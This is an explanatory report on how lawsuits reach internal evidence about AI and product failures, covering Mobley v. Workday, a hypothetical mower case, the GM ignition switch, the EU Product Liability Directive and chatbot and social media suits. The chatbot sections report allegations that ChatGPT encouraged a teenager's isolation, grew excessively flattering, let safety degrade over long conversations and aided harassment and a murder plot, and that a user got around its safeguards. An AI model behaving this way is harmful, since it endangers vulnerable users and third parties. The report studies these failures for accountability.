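Mobley's pleadings described Workday's AI as more or less one system that scored, ranked and screened people. In its written answers to the plaintiffs' questions, Workday described separate features. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes the company's description of one of them, Candidate Skills Match, which employers can switch on or off. The feature uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and the application, then works out how closely they match. The employer sees one of six results: strong, good, fair, low, pending or unable to score.

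The plaintiffs also challenged a second product, Workday Assessment Connector, alleging that it learned which kinds of applicants an employer disliked and recommended fewer of them. Workday's lawyer told the judge that the Connector was only a bridge to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence for this. By November 2026, Workday's list of the challenged features no longer included the Connector.

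The other two features on that list, Spotlight and Fetch, came with HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024, a year after Mobley sued. Spotlight rates how well an application fits the job requirements, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs, including past applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) reports Workday's position that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them.

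Workday makes this point to resist a group lawsuit, but it would also matter to an engineer. A fault in the way Candidate Skills Match reads a CV might not exist in Spotlight, and retraining one would not fix the other. Fetch could also do a different kind of harm if it passed over older people, because they would not be told about the job and so would never receive a rejection email.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, a group suit that people must choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday replied that nobody could belong to the group because it makes no recommendations. The judge pointed to the six results and said that a person rated "low" could qualify.

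She then had to define the event, and she set three conditions. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday had rejected the person automatically. She left the parties to work out whether a "good" rating counts as a recommendation. Anyone compiling a database of hiring-tool failures would have to answer the same question before counting them.

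The suit has also produced figures on how widely Workday's software is used. Workday argued that the group was too big to notify, saying that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software since September 2020. The judge called this a rough estimate that ignored the limits she had set on the group. On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked her to also certify nationwide classes, which would include people without requiring them to sign up. They cited a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

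These figures work out to about one offer for every 13 applications. How suspicious Mobley's 100 straight rejections look depends on his chance of an offer for each job. If he had the average 1-in-13 chance each time, and each application was independent, he would be rejected 100 times in a row by luck about once in 2,700 tries. But popular jobs draw far more than 13 applicants for each offer. If his chance was 2% per job, he would have had a 13% probability of being rejected every time without any discrimination.

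Both totals cover everyone who applied through Workday's system, including applicants to employers that had never switched on an AI feature, so neither is the right denominator for measuring the effect of Candidate Skills Match. An analyst would instead need the number of applications the tool scored, broken down by age group and rating, and the share in each category that led to an interview.

Even the number of employers that have a feature switched on is hard to determine. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, but that figure is not limited to users of its AI features. Its November 2026 filings refer to 112 employers that had enabled one of the three features and nearly 500 that had not, but these appear to be the employers in the plaintiffs' own declarations. The plaintiffs are rejected applicants who did not pick employers at random, so these counts cannot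 establish that about a fifth of Workday's customers use the features.

Workday argues that the declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at both sets of employers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications fail at any employer and people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejections. A tool could halve an older applicant's chance of an interview without changing the kind of outcome the applicant describes.

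### Missing tests, scores and ages

The plaintiffs' theory of the cause is that Workday trains its AI on information about each employer's existing staff, so the model learns to favor similar applicants. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs also suggest that a model could infer race from other details, such as Mobley's degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Anyone with access to the software could test whether the college affects the result by changing it on an otherwise identical CV.

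Workday has run its own bias tests on all three features, but the plaintiffs cannot get the data. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covers the data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she reasoned that Workday's lawyers had curated the data, that its purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that Workday had not submitted it to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but the judge ruled that disclosing that the tests existed did not waive it.

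According to Favro's *AI Governance*, she found that the tests had some value as evidence, though they were not the best evidence of disparate impact. Workday had restricted the data, the testing code and the results to people who needed them for legal advice, which helped its case for privilege.

The ruling has a drawback for safety. Maatman and his colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that companies run their bias testing under the direction of lawyers. A company that follows this advice can still fix what it finds, but it has a reason to keep the results from engineers who are not helping the lawyers. Outsiders also lose what may be the only direct measurement of the fault. A law that requires published audits, as New York City's does for some hiring tools, leaves companies less room to withhold results.

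The same order left the plaintiffs without the applicants' records. Workday stores them, but under its contracts the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in them (quoted in CDF Labor Law, 2026). A year earlier, Judge Lin had thought that Workday could probably obtain the data because the contracts make an exception for court orders. Judge Beeler decided that this exception did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand, so she could not make Workday produce them. The plaintiffs would have to ask the employers, but some of those they had subpoenaed had already told them to ask Workday.

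The plaintiffs did win one category of documents. Workday uses its own AI tools to hire, so the judge ordered it to hand over its EEO-1 reports and its records for the Labor Department office that supervises federal contractors. These may show whether Workday knew of demographic disparities in its own hiring. But they are a poor substitute for scores. An EEO-1 report counts a company's employees by race, sex and job category, and leaves out their ages and all rejected applicants.

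Some of the evidence is missing because the plaintiffs' lawyers were slow to look for it, though an agency investigator can be slow too. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a customer list on October 7, 2025, but by mid-January had not sent a single subpoena to an outside company. They also appeared not to have downloaded whole volumes of Workday's documents until months after receiving them. She postponed the deadline for their class motion, asked how they planned to do better, and questioned whether they could adequately represent a group that might include hundreds of millions of people.

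More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, and Workday says that for the overwhelming majority "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored them. The way people joined makes this claim believable. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025), applicants themselves had to name the employers they had applied to, because the judge had accepted in her *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) that disclosing Workday's general customer list could harm the company. An outside administrator then compared the names with a list of employers that had used one of the features at any time since September 2020. A match showed that the employer had used the feature at some point, but not that it was on when that person applied.

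Under the plan, the parties would later get the actual results from the employers, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that Workday's AI had not recommended them. Workday has confirmed that it can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consents. So the evidence may be missing only because nobody has retrieved the scores.

Age is harder to analyse because, according to Workday, the data that the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Workday says their expert therefore did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, it is a serious gap in an age discrimination case that has been running since 2023. Judge Lin had expected that graduation years or work histories could stand in for age, but Workday noted in 2025 that Mobley and others in the group had sometimes left signs of their age off their applications. People who fear age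 discrimination have good reason to do that, and an analysis that relied on graduation years would miss those who did.

The age claim could also fail, whatever the scores showed, if a higher court decides that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The judge ruled that it does, and Workday asked to appeal that ruling immediately. She refused in July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so a higher court may not consider the question until much later.

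On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to reject the proposed classes and break up the age collective. It described itself as a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, and argued that a court would have to examine each employer's hiring job by job. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, almost six years after Mobley filed his charge. If she breaks up the collective, each of its 15,000 members will have to continue alone and will need records from employers that have so far been reluctant to provide them.

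## How does a product liability suit reach a company's internal evidence?

People who sue over a defective product use the same federal rules of pre-trial discovery as Derek Mobley's lawyers, who have spent years trying to get records that Workday says belong to its customers. Product liability plaintiffs usually have an easier time because the defendant designed the product and keeps the design records.

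In another invented case, a robotic lawnmower uses a camera and an image-recognition model to avoid people. Its maker updates the software over the internet every few weeks. The mower fails to stop for a four-year-old girl lying in the grass and injures her foot. Her parents sue the maker in US federal court on her behalf.

### From the court pleading to the test bench

The suit must first survive a motion to dismiss. The parents have to allege facts that make a defect plausible before they see any of the company's internal evidence. They know that the mower did not stop, they know what the company promised in the manual, and they may have found other owners describing similar accidents online. That could well be enough for a mower. A defect is harder to allege when software fails invisibly, as Mobley found when the judge dismissed the first version of his suit. Pre-trial discovery normally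 begins only after the two sides have met to plan it, and some judges postpone it until they have ruled on the motion.

The duty to preserve evidence starts earlier, as soon as the company can reasonably expect a suit. A letter from the parents' lawyer in the week after the accident would trigger it. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, a judge can act against a company that later loses electronic data because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the data were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The company faces no penalty if the mower overwrote its log after 48 hours and nobody had yet threatened to sue.

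The next update will replace the model on the mower, so preserving evidence about an AI product takes more than leaving files alone. Unless someone stores the old model, its settings and the software that ran it, nobody will be able to reproduce the failure.

The parents may then demand any material relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* lists six factors that courts must weigh when judging proportionality: the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The material need not be admissible at trial.

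The log from the girl's own mower passes this test easily. Logs from all 200,000 mowers on the market would show how often the model fails to detect people, but the maker would object to the cost. The judge might allow a sample, or only the logs of mowers that hit something. With only the logs of mowers that hit something, the parents could count accidents but couldn't calculate how often the model fails to detect people.

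The company generally has 30 days to respond to a written request for documents. The parents' lawyers would ask for the version history, the results of safety evaluations, earlier complaints and the engineers' messages. Suppose the messages show that owners complained about early mowers repeatedly stopping for piles of leaves, so the team made the model wait until it was more certain before it stopped the blades. An outside test could show that the mower misses children lying down, but it could not reveal that trade-off. The wording of a request also matters, because a demand for complaints about "failure to detect persons" could miss a report that a support worker had filed under "blade noise".

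In depositions, lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. The parents' lawyers could use them to connect the documents to decisions by asking who approved the change and which alternatives the team rejected. Each side may take ten depositions without the judge's permission, and each is normally limited to one day of seven hours. The company must also send someone prepared to answer on its behalf about topics the parents choose.

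The parents' expert can also inspect and test the product, for example by downloading the log, putting a doll in the grass and running the preserved model on thousands of photographs. Such a test would yield an error rate, which neither side produced in Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI. The expert must explain the data and reasoning in a written report, which the maker's expert will check for mistakes.

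If the company refuses to hand something over, the parents must try to resolve the disagreement with it directly before filing a motion to compel. If the judge grants the motion and the company disobeys the order, the judge can treat disputed facts as proven, exclude the company's evidence or even rule against it without a trial.

When people in several states sue over the same product, a panel of federal judges can send all the federal suits to one judge for the pre-trial stage. The company then produces its documents once, and the plaintiffs share the cost of experts that no single family could afford. Consolidation also brings many accidents together, so someone can check whether they cluster in one software version. The suits are supposed to return to their original courts for trial, but most settle first.

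### Legal elements and root causes

All these tools serve to prove or disprove the elements of a legal claim. An engineer investigating the same accident would ask different questions.

| Element | What the parents try to prove | What an engineer would also ask |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | A safer design was feasible, such as a more cautious model or a touch sensor | What new failures would the safer design cause? |
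| Warning | The manual did not warn clearly enough about children | Do owners follow such warnings? |
| Knowledge | The company knew of the danger or should have known | Why did earlier complaints not reach the engineers? |
| Causation | The defect caused this injury | What else contributed, and where could it happen again? |

Investigators looking for a root cause keep asking why until they reach something the company can change, but the parents' lawyers can stop at the first cause that wins the case. If the change to the model proves a defect, they have little reason to find out why the company's test images included no children lying down. The maker's lawyers will look for causes that shift the blame, such as a dirty lens or an unsupervised child. These may also have contributed, so the two sides together can uncover more than either would alone. However, neither side has a reason to combine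 their findings into one explanation.

Lawyers tend to investigate thoroughly what a company knew, because proof that it ignored a known danger can increase the damages. This evidence is also useful for safety because it can show where in the company people stopped passing on a warning.

### The General Motors ignition switch

Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when she lost control of her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt. Her parents sued General Motors (GM) in a state court, where the discovery rules resemble the federal ones. Their side first suspected the power steering, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Then they obtained the data from the car's black box, which showed that the key had been in the "accessory" position when the car crashed and that the engine speed had dropped to zero three or four seconds earlier.

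According to WTOP, GM's documents showed the family's lawyer, Lance Cooper, that engineers had known for years before the crash that the switch could easily slip out of the "run" position. GM had sent dealers a bulletin explaining how to fix the problem if a customer complained, but had not recalled the cars.

The decisive evidence came from the switches. NSPE's *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014) describes the work of Mark Hood, a Florida engineer who examined the switch for the family. He compared it with newer Cobalt switches and found that they had different internal parts, which made them much less likely to slip. Ray DeGiorgio, GM's lead switch designer, testified that he knew nothing about a change. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that he had approved it in 2006 and kept the old part number.

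GM's investigators had also missed the change. One of them had noticed that a pattern of airbag failures ended after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed, but DeGiorgio denied it when asked in 2009. His denial and the unchanged part number misled the investigators for years, according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), which GM commissioned from an outside lawyer. According to a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, GM came to understand the change in 2013, when the family's expert took the switches apart. GM recalled the first cars about ten months later.

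The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had far more cases than Cooper did. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* counts 2,004 reports of deaths and injuries that GM filed through 2013 on the models it later recalled. The Center is an advocacy group and a critic of GM, and its count includes crashes with other causes. The reports did not reveal what an engineer found by comparing two parts. The reporting form had no code for the ignition switch, and GM listed the component in Melton's death as "Unknown". NHTSA also had a good clue from a federal investigation of a 2006 crash in Wisconsin, which had noted that the switch had moved.

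An AI developer that changes a model without changing its name creates the same problem GM did when it changed a switch but kept the part number. The problem may be worse with AI, because an expert can buy an old switch from a parts dealer but can rarely get last year's version of a model that runs on the developer's servers. If the developer has deleted that version, nobody can compare it with the current one.

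The case also exposed a problem in how GM handled its own information. In *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin* (Millikin, 2014), GM's general counsel told senators that he had reorganised the legal staff to share information and spot trends, and had made a senior lawyer the chief legal adviser to the head of vehicle safety.

### Tobacco and Firestone

The suits against US cigarette makers produced much more evidence. Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross sued the companies in 1994 and made them hand over more than 30 million pages. A judge also ordered the release of tens of thousands of documents that the companies had tried to withhold as confidential legal advice, because privilege does not protect communications that further a fraud. The plaintiffs suing Workday, by contrast, have so far failed to overcome the company's claim of privilege over its bias tests.

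The 1998 settlement required the tobacco companies to open their documents to the public. The University of California, San Francisco, now keeps millions of them in an online archive, where researchers who weren't involved in the suits can study what the companies knew about nicotine and addiction. But smokers had been suing since the 1950s, so the evidence came decades too late for many of them. Getting the documents released also required a state that could afford to keep fighting and was determined to make publication a condition of settling.

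Lawyers who find evidence of a defect can keep it from regulators, as the Firestone case shows. In August 2000, Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tires whose treads could peel off. Many were on Ford Explorers, which tended to roll over when this happened. Keith Bradsher reported in The New York Times in June 2001 that a group of plaintiffs' lawyers and safety consultants had recognised the pattern in 1996. They did not tell NHTSA, because they feared that an investigation that found no defect would damage their clients' suits. By the newspaper's count, 190 people died in the following four years.

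The lawyers' fear was reasonable, and their duty was to their clients. Lawsuits are therefore an unreliable warning system, because the people who first see a pattern may have good reasons to keep quiet. Congress responded in 2000 with a law that led to early warning reports. GM later described a faulty component as "Unknown" in these reports.

### Can lawsuits learn what regulators cannot?

Wagner (2006; final version 2007) argues in *When All Else Fails* that regulators are not always better than courts at making products safe, though most lawyers and much of the public assume they are. She argues that litigation is sometimes the only way to encourage safety when manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge it. In a 2008 text for the Center for Progressive Reform, the law professor Nina Mendelson added that information from lawsuits can prompt new regulation. She cited a medical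 journal article that found that changes to drug labels often trailed the evidence by several years.

The GM case supports Wagner and goes somewhat beyond her argument, since GM's own safety staff learned something from the suit. Firestone counts against her, because the lawyers had information that the regulator lacked. Pre-trial discovery is also limited to what a company has recorded or what an expert can still test. If the mower's maker never evaluated the model on children, the parents will find no evaluation results.

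Wagner's argument is weaker where the regulator can demand the same records. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to require information from developers of general-purpose AI models and fine them. About three weeks later, the European Commission sent some of these developers questions about their safety practices, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But the office still has to know what to ask for, and a plaintiff's lawyer with one badly injured client may have a better idea.

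Another objection is that courts are bad at regulating. A chapter on safety regulation in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) criticizes courts for turning themselves into "little regulatory agencies". The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012) reviews the evidence and finds that liability has prompted some safety improvements, but that courts make unpredictable awards and handle uncertainty badly, which hurts new products most. These objections are to what courts do with evidence, so a regulator could accept them and still want to read the documents.

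In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares liability and regulation more systematically, using four factors: whether companies or the regulator know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for all the harm they do, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better when companies know more, because it lets them choose their precautions and makes them pay if they choose badly. The case for regulation is stronger when companies might escape being sued or be unable to pay for the harm.

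Both liability and regulation can lead to the wrong amount of safety testing. Suppose an extra test costs the mower's maker $200,000 and cuts the probability of a $10 million harm from 10% to 5%. The test is worth doing because it reduces the expected harm by $500,000. But if only 30% of such harms lead to a successful suit, the test reduces the maker's expected payments by just $150,000, so the maker skips it. A regulator could require the test from everyone. But if the regulator cannot tell products apart, it will also require the test from a maker whose product could do at most $2 million of harm. With the same fall in probability, that maker would spend $200,000 to prevent at most $100,000 of expected harm.

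Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally best, since neither is always better. A regulator can set a minimum standard for everyone, and the threat of suits can push makers of riskier products to do more.

One of Shavell's factors favours liability for AI, because a developer usually knows more about its model than any official does, but another favours regulation, because many victims never learn that software harmed them. Shavell's analysis also takes each side's knowledge as given, so it omits the benefit of a lawsuit that informs the regulator, as the GM suit did.

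Shavell later became more sceptical of product liability. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that for widely sold products, market pressure and regulation already give makers strong reasons to be careful, so the high legal costs of product suits may outweigh their benefits. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that the evidence does not support this, and that injured people should be able to hold a manufacturer to account. For AI, the argument against product suits depends largely on whether buyers can tell which products are dangerous. The mower's maker will not lose sales over a fault that buyers have no way to discover, and a lawsuit may reveal that fault to them.

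### Europe's new rules for software

In most of continental Europe, the girl's parents could not make the company search its files so widely. The judge controls how evidence is gathered, a party usually has to identify the specific documents it wants, and lawyers do not question the other side's engineers under oath before trial.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, will narrow this gap for products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Makers are liable for defects even if they were not careless. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

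The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. According to its preamble, discrimination and violations of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim. The parents could therefore sue under the directive, but the rejected job applicant could not. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could sue only if ChatGPT's false story had caused him medically recognised psychological harm or another listed harm.

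A claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The company must then hand over relevant evidence at its disposal, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must be able to protect trade secrets. The court can also order the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a company may have to compile or classify material to do so, and that Belgium's government accepts that this duty goes beyond the country's existing rules. A clear summary could help the claimant more than a large set of unsorted files, but the defendant would write it.

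If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same applies if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Under the preamble, the claimant need not explain how an AI system works. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

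The presumptions make it easier for the parents to win, but they could leave the cause unknown. The mower's maker might rather lose one case than disclose an evaluation that hundreds of other families could use. Or it might open its files to prove that the model worked properly. Much depends on how strict the courts are, and Taylor Wessing's *Product liability directive* notes that nobody yet knows whether a minor lapse in disclosure will trigger the presumption or whether key information must be missing.

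Two other rules should bring out evidence that engineers need. A maker cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the maker's control. This makes version histories and decisions about updates relevant to many claims. In 2015, the EU Court of Justice also ruled that a pacemaker could count as defective if its product group failed much more often than normal, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty (discussed in Mondaq's *Defective by design*). If courts apply this reasoning to software, claimants will have a strong reason to ask how often a particular version fails, which depends on how many people used it.

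The directive also requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal and supreme courts, and requires the Commission to collect them in a public database. This will make the outcomes of product liability cases easier to compare than those of GDPR complaints. But the database will leave out settlements and cases that end in the lower courts, and the directive does not require anyone to publish the evidence behind the judgments.

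Many countries will miss the December 9 deadline for writing the directive into national law. By Reed Smith's count in August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) noted that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. Where the national law is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company.

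A second directive, the AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped the rejected applicant. It dealt with claims that someone's fault had caused harm through an AI system, which could have included discrimination in hiring. It would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). The Commission saw little prospect of agreement among governments, and its withdrawal of the proposal became official on October 6, 2025 (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

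A year later, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act regulates hiring software, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant the right to demand the vendor's test results to support her own claim.

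## What have lawsuits over chatbots and social media shown about how the products fail?

A doctor can examine a wound from a mower, but it is harder to prove that software damaged someone's mind. Until 2026, no US jury had decided whether the design of a social media app could do so. In the case that reached a Los Angeles jury that winter, K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said that she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that they had harmed her mental health. On March 25 the jury found Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google, negligent. It awarded her $6 million and held Meta 70% responsible. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

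US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so one plaintiff's lawyers challenged features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. This gave them access to the companies' files on how they had designed their apps.

### What Meta's files showed

One of those files is Project MYST, a survey Meta ran with the University of Chicago that asked 1,000 teenagers and their parents about social media use. TechCrunch reported from the trial that parental supervision had little association with how attentive teenagers were to their own use, and that teenagers who had been through difficult experiences were less attentive. Meta's lawyer replied that the survey measured whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not whether they were addicted. The result is also only a correlation, and parents may supervise most closely the children who already have trouble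 stopping. But Meta offers parents supervision tools as a safeguard, and the survey gave it a good reason to test whether those tools work.

Other documents showed that Meta had estimated that about 4 million children under 13 were on Instagram in 2015, although its rules barred them. A 2018 presentation included the line "we must bring them in as tweens", referring to teenagers. A later document listed as a milestone a rise in average daily use from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the company used such numbers to check performance, not as targets, and that he wished it had become better at identifying underage users sooner. Jurors also saw Google documents that likened some of Google's products to a casino, and a message in which a Meta employee compared Instagram to a drug. Such remarks probably impress a jury more than they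 would help an engineer, because they don't identify which feature kept people scrolling.

A separate group of federal suits, brought by school districts and others, revealed an experiment from a Meta project called Project Mercury. In 2020, Meta's researchers had people stop using Facebook for a week. The public first learned of the study through passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers had selected. According to a plaintiffs' brief that Reuters reported on in November 2025, the participants then felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta dropped the project. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, since people who expected to feel better without Facebook did. That objection is fair, because nobody can quit Facebook without knowing it, but it is also a reason to design a better experiment rather than abandon the work, as the brief alleges Meta did.

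The Los Angeles verdict is a finding, but a narrow one. The jury decided that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman, but it did not have to say how much each feature contributed. Meta had argued that her troubles came from her home life, and Google had argued that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social network. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube appealed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

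### Character.AI and the first transcripts

Chatbots save conversations, so users can often show everything the chatbot told them. This has allowed families to file detailed lawsuits before any company handed over documents. K.G.M., by contrast, could not show the jury everything Instagram had put on her screen over a decade.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. Her court filing quoted his conversations with the chatbots. A review of court dockets, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), describes the only substantive ruling in the case. In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concern defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools, rather than ideas expressed in it. She declined, at that stage, to hold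 that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution.

Those missing tools are the clearest lesson for an engineer, and anyone could notice them without company records. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, before any court had found a defect. Company files might have shown how its models behaved in tests, or how many other children had similar conversations. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case subject to reopening, and on October 15 the plaintiffs gave notice that they were dropping it permanently. According to Moen, the docket does not include the settlement terms, and three other families' suits also ended in settlements that month.

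Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12. It now plans to sell, license or dispose of all or substantially all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer may see little value in keeping superseded models, and without them nobody could replay the conversations that the families complained about.

### Raine v. OpenAI and long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI on August 26. In their complaint, they allege that he first asked ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and later confided suicidal thoughts, and that it at times discouraged him from turning to his family.

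On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, acknowledging that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. For instance, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at the first mention of suicide but give an answer that broke its own rules many messages later. OpenAI volunteered this information, which is among the most useful to have come out so far about chatbot failures. An engineer can test for the problem by sending the same message at the fifth turn of a conversation and at the five-hundredth.

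In its formal answer to the suit in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had got around its safeguards. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public has only the excerpts that each side chose, and these do not show how far into a conversation the answers got worse.

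The Raines also say that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that it never ended a conversation. If so, the system detected the risk, and the failure was in the response. The fix would be a rule for when to end a conversation or bring in a person, and a better detector would add little. Only OpenAI's records, not the transcripts, can show whether the flags existed at the time, whether anyone saw them, and who decided what a flag should trigger.

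In a similar suit, a woman represented by the law firm Edelson (2026) says that ChatGPT helped her former partner produce fake psychological reports to harass her, and that OpenAI's safety system had flagged him earlier. OpenAI has confirmed one such case. It banned a person's account in June 2025 but did not tell the police about the account until after that person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Journalists made this public, and families sued afterwards.

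In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Whether OpenAI had flagged his account internally would be a good test of its claim that it could not have known.

Changes between versions of a chatbot are harder to study from a user's phone. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to argue that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm, based on a comparison of guidelines the company had published over the years. Earlier guidelines required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm, while those of May 2024 barred it from changing the subject or ending the conversation. There is a reasonable case for the newer rule, because a flat refusal may leave a distressed person alone. Judging whether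 it did more harm than good would require OpenAI's test results from before and after the change, if it ran such tests.

Many of the other suits concern GPT-4o, the model that became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so an expert would now need OpenAI's help to reproduce those conversations.

### More suits, more kinds of failure

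The later cases are more varied. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that sues technology companies, announced three in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. According to the suit, philosophical conversations with ChatGPT had convinced him that life was suffering. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of conversation drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering.

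Google faces a lawsuit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man. His family claims that he first used the Gemini chatbot for things like help with his writing and became dangerously deluded over two months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026).

The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege a more specific failure, that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the anti-seizure medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A doctor could judge such an answer in minutes, and an engineer could ask current models the same question now. Philosophical conversations are much harder to turn into a test, because each reply may look safe on its own.

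In some suits the injured person never used the chatbot. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusions about him and gave her a plan to kill him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The stalking victim and the people shot in Florida also took no part in the conversations. These cases lack the advantage of a transcript unless the user, the police or the company provides it.

State governments have also sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses suits that eight states filed on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida sued. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Their complaints rely on examples of harm, whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions, so they add few new facts about how ChatGPT fails. That could change if the states obtain OpenAI's files. A case that several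 states brought against Meta ended in a $16.7 billion settlement, according to *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

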